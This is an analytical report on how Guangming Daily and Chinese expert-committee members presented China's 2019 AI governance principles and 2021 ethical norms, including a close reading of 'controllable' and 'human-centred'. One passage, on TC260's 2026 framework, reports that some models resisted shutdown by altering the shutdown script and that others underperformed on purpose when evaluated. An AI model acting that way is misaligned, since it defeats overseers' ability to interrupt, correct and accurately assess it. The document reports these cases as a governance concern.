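# Guangming Daily's coverage of China's 2019 AI governance principles and 2021 AI ethical norms

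## The newspaper, the expert committee and the two documents

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the expert committee) is a group of Chinese scholars and industry figures that works under the Ministry of Science and Technology. In June 2019 it issued eight principles in *Governance Principles for New Generation AI: Developing Responsible AI* (the 2019 Principles). In September 2021 it issued a longer document, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI* (the 2021 Norms), for people who regulate, build, sell or use AI. Neither document is a law. Officials and scholars explain such documents to the Chinese public partly through the press, including Guangming Daily (光明日报), a national Communist Party newspaper for intellectuals.

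### Guangming Daily and its website

The China Democratic League, one of the small parties that the Communist Party recognises, founded Guangming Daily in June 1949 with the Communist leadership's approval. Intellectuals favoured the paper, and the philosopher Feng Youlan and the novelist Ba Jin wrote for it, according to the *Guangming Daily* entry on Lingua Sinica, a reference site on Chinese-language media. In 1957, during the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the authorities labelled 18 of the staff "rightists", including the editor-in-chief, Chu Anping, and the Party's propaganda department began to supervise the paper directly.

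Formal control came later, when the Party's Central Committee took over the paper's leadership and sponsorship in November 1982. Since 1994 the paper has been an institution directly under the Central Committee, managed by the Central Publicity Department (also translated "Propaganda Department"). These dates come from the *Guangming Daily* profile by State Media Monitor, a research project that classifies the world's state media by ownership, funding and editorial control. The project found no independent board, charter or outside body that protects the editors' independence. It also found that public money goes towards the paper's basic running costs. The first newsprint tender of 2026, worth about 106 million yuan, lists fiscal funds as its source of money.

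Guangming Daily is assigned to cover education, science, culture and ideas. Officials, academics and analysts write for it, and it circulates widely among government bodies, enterprises and state universities, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Original Source*. Its articles on AI ethics are therefore better evidence of what the Party is content for scholars and officials to read than of what Chinese scholars think in private.

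Articles in Guangming Daily carry different weight, which has to be inferred from who wrote and who cleared them. A news report on a new official document gets most of its authority from the body that issued the document. Commentary varies more. A piece under an ordinary personal byline has the backing of its author and the editors who approved it, but a piece by a "special commentator" can come from much higher up. The famous example is *Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth*, which Guangming Daily ran on 11 May 1978 and which helped to open the debate that preceded China's reform era. The article had appeared a day earlier in an internal journal of the Central Party School, after the senior Party leader Hu Yaobang had reviewed it. State Media Monitor interprets the episode as a sign that the paper was useful to one side of an argument inside the Party, which seems right.

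Theory-page essays are usually longer and more academic, and many come from outside the paper. A call for contributions from the National Planning Office of Philosophy and Social Science, *“国家社科基金”专刊、专栏征稿启事* (2012), invited holders of state research grants and other scholars to send Guangming Daily pieces of 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The paper's theory department plans, selects and edits such essays. Guangming Daily's profile of the department's head, *孙明泉同志事迹材料* (2026), describes the work as explaining the Party's current doctrine in a systematic and scholarly way, and counts more than 1,200 essays and study notes in one special series since the Party congress of 2022. A professor's theory essay on AI thus has the editors' approval and fits the Party's line, but publication does not make it government policy or binding on any ministry or company.

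Guangming Net (光明网, gmw.cn), the newspaper's website, carries the paper's articles alongside material from elsewhere. Its chief editor, Yang Gu (2016), wrote in *网络科普“三贴近”的有益探索* that the site keeps in step with the publicity plans of the Party leadership and the newspaper in daily reporting, in aggregating news and on major occasions. A reprint on the site has therefore passed a political filter, but it is not the newspaper's own article. On 30 July 2026, for example, the site's theory channel carried *完善治理促进人工智能造福人类* ("Improve governance so that AI benefits humanity"), an essay by the law professor Shen Haien (2026). The page has Guangming Net's logo and the name of a Guangming Net editor, but the source given under the headline is Economic Daily, a different central newspaper, so it would be wrong to quote the essay as Guangming Daily's view.

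### The expert committee

The committee grew out of the national AI plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. Most of the plan is industrial strategy, aimed at making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ethics takes up less of it but has its own timetable. *Full Translation* (2017), by DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy, lists ethical norms "in some areas" by 2020, an initial system of laws and norms by 2025, and a more comprehensive one by 2030. Newspaper articles about AI principles also fit the plan's instructions for the media. Under the heading "public opinion guidance", the plan called for old and new media to spread word of progress in AI, so that its healthy development would become a consensus across society, and to respond to the social, theoretical and legal challenges it might bring.

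To carry out the plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology launched two bodies in November 2017: a Promotion Office with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, and a Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people, mostly senior scientists. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists the committee's members in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. A separate expert committee wrote the two documents, though one man, Xue Lan, sat on both committees.

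The expert committee dates from early 2019. According to the official notice of the principles, the committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Promotion Office set it up to strengthen research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI and to promote global governance. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives the month as February, while *Translation* (2019), published by the Washington think tank New America and drawing on Xue's account, gives March. The February date may come from the Promotion Office's yearly work conference, held on 15 February.

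New America names seven members of the expert committee as of June 2019. Five worked at universities or research institutes: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two came from companies: Zhou Bowen from the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi from Megvii, which is best known for facial recognition.

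Xue, a scholar of public policy, chaired the committee, and Schwarzman College's profile *薛澜* still lists him as the committee's chair. Zeng, an AI researcher, was a member. *Advisory and Working Groups*, a page on his BrainCog site, dates his membership from 2019. *Yi ZENG* (2025), a biography from the Singapore conference SCAI, calls him a "board member". This probably means an ordinary member, because Zhang's China Daily article *New principles in place for future AI growth* (2019) describes the whole committee as a board of experts.

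The committee's role is advisory, and neither document gives it the power to inspect or punish anyone. Xue described its task as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. In the last chapter of the 2021 Norms, the committee also gave itself the job of interpreting them and guiding their implementation.

### The 2019 Principles

Drafting the principles was the committee's main task for 2019, and it finished within a few months. The official notice describes an online call for suggestions, repeated discussion among experts, and consultation with various parties, but it does not name the people consulted. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist outside the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. Other Chinese groups were doing similar work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published its Beijing AI Principles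 on 28 May, and an industry alliance had released a draft pledge on self-discipline three days later.

In a short preamble the committee addresses "various parties related to AI development", in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The eight principles follow, each a paragraph long in the original:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve humanity's common well-being and fit human values, and nobody should abuse it.
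2. Fairness and justice: developers should eliminate bias and discrimination at every stage, from acquiring data to putting a product to use.
3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should save resources, narrow the gaps between regions and help disadvantaged groups adapt, without data or platform monopolies.
4. Respect for privacy: people have a right to know and to choose, and should be able to revoke permission to use their data.
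5. Security and controllability: AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and step by step open to audit and tracing.
6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and the people whom AI serves should each have clear responsibilities, and people should hear of possible risks.
7. Open collaboration: disciplines, sectors and countries should work towards a common international framework that respects each country's own principles.
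8. Agile governance: those in charge should find and resolve risks promptly while innovation continues, and should keep studying the risks of more advanced future AI.

DigiChina's English translation does not match the Chinese exactly in a few places where the difference matters. It translates part of the first principle as "respecting human rights", but the committee wrote 尊重人类权益, which is closer to "respecting the rights and interests of humanity", and did not use the standard Chinese term for human rights (人权). The eighth principle ends with AI developing in a direction good for humanity (人类), which DigiChina translates as "beneficial to society". In the fifth principle, 安全 means both safety from accidents and security from attack, so DigiChina translates it as "secure/safe".

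Most of the principles are not addressed to anyone in particular. The sixth mentions developers and users, but few of the duties in the eight paragraphs clearly belong to a software company rather than to the state or the company's customers.

### The 2021 Norms

The second document deals with that problem. The committee released it on 25 September 2021 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, and Xue gives his reasons for choosing the venue in Schwarzman College's interview *薛澜*. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology's notice *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the drafting again had three stages, this time special-topic research, concentrated drafting and a round of comments, and the drafters took account of public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The opening lines present the Norms as a more detailed implementation of the 2019 Principles.

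Article 3 sets out six basic norms that apply to everybody. The first is to advance human welfare, and it includes the phrase "human-centred" (以人为本), which does not appear in the 2019 text. The second, fairness and justice, includes a duty to offer vulnerable groups an alternative where they need one. The third protects privacy and security. Under the fourth, on controllability and trustworthiness, people may decline an AI service, leave it or stop the system. The fifth, on accountability, makes humans "the ultimately responsible entities", in the Georgetown centre's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The sixth, on ethical literacy, has no counterpart among the eight principles. Under it, people should learn about AI ethics, join the discussion and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

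The committee then divided AI work into four kinds of activity and distributed 18 specific requirements among them.

| Activity | What it covers | Specific requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Strategy, policy, law, technical standards, allocation of resources, supervision | Five (articles 5–9): agile governance; leading by example; correct use of power; risk prevention; inclusiveness and openness |
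| Research and development | Scientific research, technology and product development | Four (articles 10–13): self-discipline; data quality; security and transparency; avoiding bias |
| Supply | Production, operation and sale of AI products and services | Four (articles 14–17): market rules; quality control; users' rights; emergency plans |
| Use | Procurement, consumption and operation of AI products and services | Five (articles 18–22): well-intentioned use; no misuse; no illegal or malicious use; reporting problems; learning the necessary skills |

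Some of the 18 are as general as anything in the 2019 text. Under article 10, for instance, researchers should be self-disciplined. Others are concrete enough that an outsider could check whether a company had followed them. Under article 16, suppliers must tell users that a product contains AI, state its functions and limits, and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. Article 17 calls for emergency mechanisms and plans to compensate for losses. Under article 13, developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms.

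The management chapter is the more surprising addition, because it gives the authorities duties too. In article 7 the committee tells those who manage AI to define the limits of their own power, and forbids them to use it improperly against the lawful rights of people and organisations. Nothing in the 2019 Principles is as direct. The committee is similarly frank in article 21, where it asks users to report "policy and law vacuums" as well as technical flaws. The quotation is from the English version of *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The first basic norm also uses the standard term for human rights, which the committee had avoided two years earlier.

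Article 25 put the Norms into effect on the day they were published. The OECD's listing of them as active and non-binding therefore fits better than AGORA's label of proposed and not yet enacted. Article 24 allows, but does not require, government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific rules based on the Norms.

The 2021 norms also narrowed or dropped parts of the 2019 principles. Agile governance and open collaboration, each a full principle in 2019, became requirements for managers only, in articles 5 and 9. The norms omit the calls to narrow regional gaps and close the digital divide, as well as the commitment to keep studying the risks of more advanced future AI. Article 8 requires managers to assess the potential risks of AI development, but it does not separately mention systems more capable than those of the time.

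## How the newspaper and committee members explained the documents

Searches by date, title and committee members' names found no Guangming Daily article from 2019 or 2021 about either document, so the arguments for the documents given here come from what committee members said in other outlets. The newspaper did run an article on the ethics of new technology in the summer of 2019, which gives some idea of what its readers were hearing at the time.

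### A Guangming Daily report from summer 2019

The reporter Fang Quyun wrote the article for Guangming Daily under the headline 科学研究怎样守好伦理之门 ("How scientific research can guard the gate of ethics"). Huanqiu, the website of the newspaper Global Times, reprinted it on 1 August 2019. The article is a news feature made up almost entirely of experts' remarks at a Chinese Academy of Sciences seminar on the ethics of science and technology. It mentions neither the 2019 Principles nor the expert committee, which had issued them only six weeks earlier. Much of the discussion is about gene editing, because in November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

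Only one speaker, Zhang Zhaoxiang of the academy's Institute of Automation, concentrated on AI. He said that if the people who label training images keep pairing women with housework, an AI system may mistake a picture of a man doing housework for one of a woman cooking. He also worried that young people might come to prefer the company of robots that learn to suit them very well, which in time would damage their social lives. The 2019 Principles cover bias in some detail, but none of the eight deals directly with emotional dependence on machines.

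Other speakers disagreed, at least in emphasis, about what ethical rules are for. Xu Zhihong, a member of the academy, wanted the government to set clear penalties and create a national authority with legal powers. Liu Zhao, who teaches law at the academy's university, said ethical norms and training are meant to protect scientists and keep research running smoothly, not to regulate them. Xu's proposal is much stronger than anything in the two AI documents, although he was talking about science in general. Liu's argument is close to the one committee members made for their own work.

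### Committee members in China Daily and on CGTN

Most of the committee members' comments in June 2019 appeared in English, in Chinese state outlets for foreign audiences. Zhang's first article for China Daily, published the day the principles were released, named no experts and quoted the phrase "safe, controllable and responsible use" without attribution. A day later Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, credited the phrase to unnamed "experts" and quoted three committee members. The word "regulate" in the headline is too strong for a document that the article calls "guiding principles".

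Xue Lan, the chairman, said that AI was changing economic structures, government, national security and relations between countries, and that it had brought new difficulties with privacy, machine ethics, safety and misuse. His example of misuse was the deepfake, a video altered with AI so well that ordinary viewers can hardly tell it has been changed. The United States Congress had held its first hearing on deepfakes the week before.

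Zeng Yi said that many countries shared these worries and that some 40 nations and international organisations had already published guidelines, so China should join the discussion and contribute its own experience. He was also more candid than the other two about the principles' weak point, which was that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social effects of what they build. He thought that educating them and the public was the key to putting the principles into practice.

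Li Renhan put more weight on rules. He wanted AI experts to work with legislators and entrepreneurs on timely rules that would limit AI's harms and keep as much of its benefit as possible. He told the paper that AI is "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think", and that regulators should steer it while leaving "room for exploration and growth". His view roughly matches the committee's eighth principle, agile governance.

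In comments to Liu for CGTN, Xue also rejected the suspicion that lax regulation explained China's rapid progress in AI. Li's explanation in China Daily is consistent with this. He credited plentiful data, many settings in which to use AI, strong research and government support. But how much data a company has depends partly on how freely it may collect it, so Li's list does not really settle whether lax regulation helped.

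Xue's denial seems a little too simple in light of a Chinese commentary published that spring by Huanqiu (2019). It describes "develop first, govern later" as one of the main lessons of 25 years of the Chinese internet. Officials let companies experiment, then ran a clean-up campaign and wrote rules once problems had accumulated. The commentator thought this approach was unsuitable for AI, which was about to spread very quickly and affect everyone directly. But the companies spending heavily on AI included the same internet platforms, which had data on about a billion users. Even if regulators were never lax about AI itself, some of its developers had grown large under light rules.

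The commentator also gave a diplomatic reason for acting, arguing that the lack of a clear system of AI governance had begun to raise doubts abroad, some of them mistaken, and that China could answer them only with institutions that met international norms. This may partly explain why committee members spoke so readily to English-language media. The CAS Institute of Automation, Zeng's employer, records in *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* that he discussed the principles on The Point, a CGTN programme, with the presenter Liu Xin and a commentator named Einar. The notice does not report what Zeng said, so it is evidence only of outreach.

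China Daily also carried a full English text of the principles, which the CAS Institute of Automation (2019) reposted. The English text is slightly firmer than the Chinese original from the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence (2019), as the expert committee was called in English. In Chinese, the committee "opposes" the theft and leaking of personal data and wants people to "guard against" illegal uses of AI, while in English both "should be strictly prohibited". The English version of the eighth principle adds that governance should be "adaptive and inclusive" and should involve many stakeholders, neither of which is in the Chinese paragraph. These changes are small, but all of them would have pleased a foreign reader who doubted that China took AI governance seriously.

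### Xue Lan's two wheels

By September 2021 the committee had released the longer Norms, which Xue explained in a short interview published by Schwarzman College, the Tsinghua college of which he is dean. The interviewer asked why the committee had chosen that year's Zhongguancun Forum for the release. Part of the reason was to spread the news as widely as possible. Xue called the forum China's best-known on technological innovation, with influence around the world.

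In the rest of his answer, Xue argued that innovators should want rules. New technologies, he said, always bring potential problems at first. If people ignore these, small problems may well grow into large ones, the whole of society may turn against the technology, and its developers may be unable to continue. Norms help prevent this by giving companies a fairly clear standard to follow, so that they can keep developing in a healthy way. They also give government departments a useful guide. He compared innovation and governance to two wheels that together drive AI forward for the benefit of all society.

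This argument suits a technology forum because it works on people who care mainly about growth. A developer unmoved by other people's loss of privacy may still care about losing the market. In his remarks in China Daily two years earlier, Xue had treated misinformation and the misuse of AI as problems in their own right, not only as threats to business.

Yin Qi, Megvii's chief executive and another member of the committee, had expressed the same fear from a company's perspective at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2020. Xinmin Weekly (2020) reported him as saying that AI had come into conflict with ethics and law many times, and that a firm that failed to defuse these "time bombs" could face ruin. Megvii had set up an AI governance committee in July 2019, the month after the principles came out, and Yin described it as the first at any Chinese AI company.

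Yin's account of Megvii's history matches the early steps of Xue's argument fairly closely. When the company took facial recognition into finance, around 2015, there were no industry standards or laws, so it worked out the governance as it developed the technology. Five years later people were scanning their faces in every part of daily life, and once-minor questions had become major ones. He thought the most important was who holds the rights to data made from a person's image. In Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), Chen Xiaoping, an AI scientist outside the committee who was setting up a separate ethics committee for the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, also called attention to public discomfort and even pessimism about AI.

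It is less certain that large problems would lead to a general revolt. Xue gave no example of a technology that society had stopped in this way, and his wording was cautious ("very possibly", "may"). At the seminar Guangming Daily covered in 2019, Zhai Xiaomei, a professor at Peking Union Medical College, said that ethicists often doubt new technologies, and gave assisted reproduction as an example. The first test-tube baby was born in 1978, and some three decades of safe practice overcame the ethical objections and won the public's acceptance. Early objections can therefore fade. Xue could fairly reply that these faded because doctors dealt with the safety problems, but then his argument is about problems that nobody fixes, and it matters a great deal which of those the public can see.

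Some of the harms that worried the committee are hard to see. Someone refused a loan by a biased system may never learn that the system was biased, or even that one was used. People won't protest bias they don't notice, so the developer can leave it in place. The two-wheels argument alone doesn't give developers a reason to remove such bias, so the committee needs a second reason, such as fairness, which the Norms do provide.

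The wheel metaphor also doesn't help much in choosing between rules, because a voluntary code, a licence and a ban could all be the second wheel. Yin, for example, wanted clear rights over facial data, as well as law and national standards for pricing and exchanging data, because no single company or industry has enough data to solve AI's central problems. Someone whose face is in the data might prefer a simple right to refuse. Both would count as governance, and either might calm the public, but they would produce very different industries.

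In a November 2021 article in the academy's bulletin, the academics Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu proposed a system in which ethical norms were one of five parts, alongside education reform, technical support, legal regulation and international cooperation. Zhang Zhaoxiang had spoken about biased image labels two years before. On that view, the 2021 Norms supply only one part of the system, and another part, most obviously the law, would have to restrain a company that ignored them.

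Xue's image is least helpful when the goals its wheels represent conflict. Suppose a product sells well and pleases its government customers but badly invades people's privacy. Slowing down would cost the company money now, while the public backlash might come years later, affect the whole industry or never happen. That company may do better by ignoring the rules, even if the industry as a whole would gain from following them. Someone then has to decide which goal gives way and be able to enforce the decision. CSET, the Georgetown centre, noted that the Norms do not provide for this.

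Xue's later concerns fit the argument less easily. According to the newsletter Pekingnology, he gave People's Daily an interview at the end of July 2026 about the risks of AI and China's responsibility in governing it. The headline was about AI's challenge to human agency (主体性). People might willingly give up some of their agency to a technology they like, and then no backlash would warn the developers.

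### The Shanghai guidelines on Guangming Net

On 30 August 2019, Guangming Net ran an article about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, with an image of a more specific set of proposals from the conference's forum on the rule of law. CSET published an English translation, *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2020). The guidelines have no named authors and no legal force, and they come from neither the newspaper nor the expert committee. They cover five subjects chosen for 2019, as part of a plan to address a few key issues each year, and list risks and legal responses for each subject.

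| Subject | Main risks | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Technical flaws, designers' bias, decisions that even developers cannot fully explain | Test key applications; require explainable systems; have governments and companies supervise together |
| Data | Loss of privacy, theft and tampering, poor data | Enforce data law strictly; support AI that needs less data; share more data between public and private bodies |
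| Intellectual property | Easy copying of algorithms, unclear ownership of data and of AI-made works | Widen patent protection; clarify who owns data; protect AI-made works that qualify as original |
| Jobs and incomes | Unemployment, shortages of new skills, wider inequality | Supervise the replacement of workers; retrain people; redistribute income |
| Legal liability | Many parties involved, unclear fault | Hold people and companies liable according to fault; use insurance for unforeseeable hazards |

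The section on liability shows most clearly how much further the Shanghai drafters went than the committee. The sixth of the 2019 Principles calls for clear responsibilities but does not divide them up. The drafters assign liability to AI's designers, producers, operators and users, because they treat present-day AI as a tool that cannot itself be liable. If an AI system in a hospital injures a patient, the designer pays for a faulty design and the hospital pays for misuse. If both were at fault, they share the cost in proportion, and if a hacker caused the injury, the hacker is liable. If nobody could have foreseen the danger when the product was at an early stage, the drafters would spread the loss through insurance or something similar.

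That last rule chooses between Xue's two wheels by favouring innovation. It spares developers the full cost of dangers they could not have predicted, while the patient still has a source of compensation. The drafters avoided that choice on data. They wanted tighter supervision of how companies acquire and use sensitive personal information, but also more data sharing and a lower cost of acquiring data. They did not explain which aim should come first when a company can get cheap data only by collecting more than people would like.

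## What "controllable" and "human-centred" mean, from 2019 to 2026

The expert committee called for controllable (可控) AI in both documents. In 2019 it asked for systems with certain technical properties. In 2021 it repeated that request and also listed rights that people should have when they deal with an AI system. It did not say clearly in either year who controls the systems.

### Control in the two documents

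The fifth of the 2019 Principles lists qualities that AI systems should have, such as transparency and openness to audit. The Chinese text mentions no person, so the auditor could be a company's own engineers, an outside inspector or a ministry. The paragraph ends with a call for what DigiChina translates as "AI security assessment and management capabilities". The Chinese word translated as "management", 管控, combines managing with controlling and often describes what authorities do, so it at least hints at a role for the state.

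Individuals get a say mainly in the fourth principle, on privacy, and only over their data. Someone could ask a company to delete her photograph from a facial recognition database, but none of the eight principles gives her a right to avoid being photographed.

The committee went much further in article 3(4) of the 2021 Norms, which includes rights to decline an AI service and to leave it or stop the system at any time. These rights come after "fully autonomous decision-making rights", in CSET's translation, and before the general demand that AI should always be under human control. CSET translates the right to stop a system as a right to "terminate" it, which is probably too strong. The Chinese text uses 中止, to suspend or break off, rather than its homophone 终止, to end for good.

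It is still unclear who holds these rights. The committee gave them to 人类 ("humans" or "humanity"), not to users or individuals. One person can decline a service or leave a conversation, but the right to suspend a system is harder to assign. A passenger should presumably be able to stop a self-driving taxi, but no single customer could reasonably have the right to halt a chatbot that millions of others are using. The operator may hold that right, or each user may hold it only over her own session.

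Some of the specific requirements help clarify these terms. Under article 16, suppliers should give users an easy way to leave the AI mode, and under article 19, people who use AI should respect other people's right not to use it. Under article 17, suppliers should also be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with laws and regulations. That phrase seems most likely to mean a regulator, though it might also cover a hospital or an ordinary user.

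A right to refuse AI does little for people who have no alternative, and the committee asked for alternatives only for vulnerable and special groups. The rights in article 3(4) also suit people who use AI better than people who are subject to someone else's use of it. A job applicant whose CV is screened by an employer's software has no interaction with the AI that she can end, and the clauses on fairness and accountability probably protect her more than the one on control.

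The 2021 norms moved the technical demands of 2019 to article 12, which is for developers, and added that systems should be understandable, verifiable and predictable.

### Whose welfare is "human-centred"?

In the documents, "human-centred" (以人为本) refers more to people as a whole than to the individual. In 2019 the committee did not use the phrase, but it already made humanity's common well-being the aim of AI development, on condition that AI safeguards the security of society and respects humanity's rights and interests.

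In 2021 the phrase "human-centred" opens the first basic norm, in a sentence that also calls for respect for human rights and compliance with the ethics of the country or region. In the next sentence the committee gives priority to the public interest and says AI should improve people's livelihoods and strengthen their "sense of gain" (获得感), an official term for the feeling of benefiting from progress.

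The two ideas can therefore conflict. Suppose a city wants to scan every metro passenger's face to find missing children. Officials could call this human-centred because it serves the public interest, while a passenger who objects could cite her right to decline. She would probably lose, because the public interest has priority, but she could still appeal to article 7, on the misuse of official power. The committee did not explain how to weigh one against the other.

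China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals it made to other countries in October 2023, combines the two texts. Its first proposal begins with "human-centred", as the 2021 norm does, then repeats the aim and conditions of the 2019 text almost word for word. It returns to the 2019 phrase "rights and interests of humanity" and omits the standard term for human rights.

### Three readings of "controllable"

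The word can reasonably mean at least three things in these documents, and each has clauses to support it.

| Reading | 2019 Principles | 2021 Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reliability: a system behaves as intended and others can check it | Principle 5: transparency, explainability, resistance to interference, tracing | Article 12: a longer list of the same kind |
| A person's power over a system | Principle 4, for personal data only | Article 3(4): decide, decline, leave, suspend; articles 16 and 19: opting out and not using AI |
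| The state's power over technology and society | Principle 1: security of society; principle 5: capacity to assess and control risks | Article 8: risk monitoring by managers; article 17: lawful intervention; article 20: no use that endangers national security |

These can differ widely. A network of street cameras may work perfectly and be under constant police control, while the people walking past have no power over it. A private chatbot that anybody can close, but that makes things up and that no regulator has examined, is nearly the opposite.

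Support for the state reading is more scattered than support for the other two, but readers noticed it at once. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* said the Norms stressed users' rights and also suited Beijing's campaign to rein in large technology companies. Both can be true, because a government that makes a company offer an exit button gives users power over the product while gaining power over the company.

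Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, also warns that the official meaning of "control" varies widely. Her examples, in DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, are political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The last is common in Chinese technology policy, but neither the 2019 nor the 2021 text has a clause that favours Chinese products.

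### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

The speech that Arcesati was discussing set the vocabulary for much of what Guangming Daily printed afterwards. Xi Jinping gave it on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he asked all countries to take a "people-centered approach", the speech's official English translation of 以人为本, and called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity". The second of his four proposals was to make AI secure and controllable. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

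That last demand reads 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 in the Chinese text of the speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). The same sixteen characters end article 3(4) of the 2021 Norms. This doesn't prove that Xi's speechwriters took the phrase from the Norms, since official phrases are widely reused. In the Norms, the phrase follows a list of things that people may do, such as decline a service or suspend a system. Xi instead used it after a list of things for institutions to build, and he did not mention a right to refuse or leave.

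Xi also asked for better measures to "forestall loss of control" (失控). Arcesati considers this the newest part of the speech and his first known mention of that danger for AI specifically. She is not sure that China's leaders share the fear of AI safety researchers abroad that advanced systems may pursue goals their makers never intended. In her view, an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech pointed to a broader idea of human control, which includes keeping human judgement and power.

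Two months later, the national standards body TC260 explained the danger in more detail in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework repeats Xi's list of institutions and the phrase about human control. It also cites industry reports of models that refused a user's instruction to stop and kept running by altering or disabling the shutdown script, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being evaluated. The framework treats this behaviour as a challenge to whether people can control and interrupt AI at all. The right to suspend a system at any time, set out in article 3(4) of the 2021 norms, is useless if the system can prevent its own shutdown, so a person's power over AI depends on engineering more than the article alone would suggest.

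### Four essays in Guangming Daily

In the three months after the speech, Guangming Daily ran at least four signed essays on AI governance. All four authors quote Xi's speech, but none mentions the 2019 Principles or the 2021 Norms. Four essays are a small sample, and the paper may have cited the documents in other articles that year. Still, these authors were writing about responsible AI for scholars and officials, and they treated the speech as a sufficient basis for their arguments.

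Wang Junsheng, an international relations scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote first, on 19 July. In Guangming Daily he uses "controllable" only when he lists the headings of Xi's four proposals. He is mostly concerned with who controls the technology internationally. He argues that a few Western companies monopolise the infrastructure of generative AI and that "algorithmic power" is displacing the traditional bodies of governance. He thinks Western AI follows the logic of capital, while China's has always served the public interest. This is too flattering to Chinese companies. In 2021 the expert committee, addressing an audience in China, thought it necessary to tell suppliers not to damage competition through data or platform monopolies.

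Wang also lists rules and initiatives among China's achievements in AI governance, starting with the July 2023 interim measures on generative AI. He credits the global initiative of October 2023 with establishing "human-centred" as a principle, although the committee had used the phrase two years before. His focus on international governance may partly explain why he leaves out the older documents, but the 2023 interim measures are domestic rules, and the 2019 Principles did call for an international framework. Perhaps he considered the older documents less important than a regulation and an initiative that Xi had proposed.

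Zheng Qinghua, an engineer and the Party secretary of Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote the essay of 7 August. He never uses the word "controllable" in Guangming Daily, but his essay gives the fullest account of the technical reading. He distinguishes the best result a model can achieve in the laboratory from the "reliable floor" (可靠下限) below which it does not fall in real use. The best result shows whether a technology is possible, but whether society will adopt it depends on the floor. For example, if two diagnostic systems have equally good average scores but one occasionally reports a tumour that isn't there, a hospital should want the other.

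Zheng concludes from this that governance has to start in the design. Regulators traditionally step in once a product exists, but with AI the risk may already lie in the choice of data, the goals, the training or the deployment, and copying then spreads it quickly. He would grade the rules by field, reach and risk, with stricter demands on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and public decisions and more freedom for ordinary assistive tools. He adds that people must not hand over value judgements and final responsibility to machines. This last point doesn't follow from reliability, because people will be tempted to hand things over to a very reliable system. Zheng therefore argues for it separately, on the grounds of human dignity and moral responsibility.

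That argument is the main subject of an 11 September article in Guangming Daily by Jiang Yong, a lecturer in Marxism at Nanjing Normal University. Quoting Marx, he argues that people apply an "inherent measure" to what they make, which he understands as value judgement and moral choice. In his view, machines can imitate human thinking but have no purposes of their own, so AI remains a tool however clever it becomes. When algorithms take part in court judgments, medical diagnosis or the allocation of resources, he says, humans must make the final decision and the algorithm may only advise.

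The person who keeps the final decision is the judge, the doctor or the official. This helps a defendant, because a judge can notice what the software missed, but it does not give the defendant the power to refuse the software, which is closer to what the committee offered in 2021. The safeguard is also easy to satisfy on paper, since a judge with a hundred cases a week may approve whatever appears on the screen and still formally make the final decision. Jiang also calls for strict ethics review in education and public services, a kind of review for which Chinese ministries had issued trial rules in April. He writes that a principle can hardly restrain technology until it becomes rules that people can apply, check and enforce.

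Jiang's wording is the closest to the speech. He uses "controllable" once, in a quotation from Xi. Several of his other sentences repeat Xi's with few changes and no quotation marks, including one that calls AI the crystallised wisdom of all humanity.

On 20 October Ding Yihao, a professor of Marxism at Northeastern University in China, began his essay in Guangming Daily with a question from Xi's speech about how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics. He quoted it without naming Xi. Ding treats "safe and controllable" as a principle that all countries should share, along with human dignity and fairness, but each country can fit its own rules to the level of risk. Medicine, finance, education and government services would need strict conditions for market entry, constant monitoring and periodic ethics reviews. In less risky fields, model evaluations and safety tests would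 be enough.

Neither the 2019 Principles nor the 2021 Norms grades AI by risk in this way, so Zheng and Ding were going beyond the committee. Ding also gives ordinary people a larger role than the other three authors do. He wants channels for objections and redress, and he writes that the public should help make the rules and assess the risks, not only complain afterwards. Companies and government would have to respond with corrections that people can verify. But he would still have the government design the system and supervise it overall. His sentence about countries that maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain matches one in TC260's framework of the month before almost word for word, so the page drew on official language from TC260 as well as from Xi.

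### The new guidelines and Xue Lan's interview

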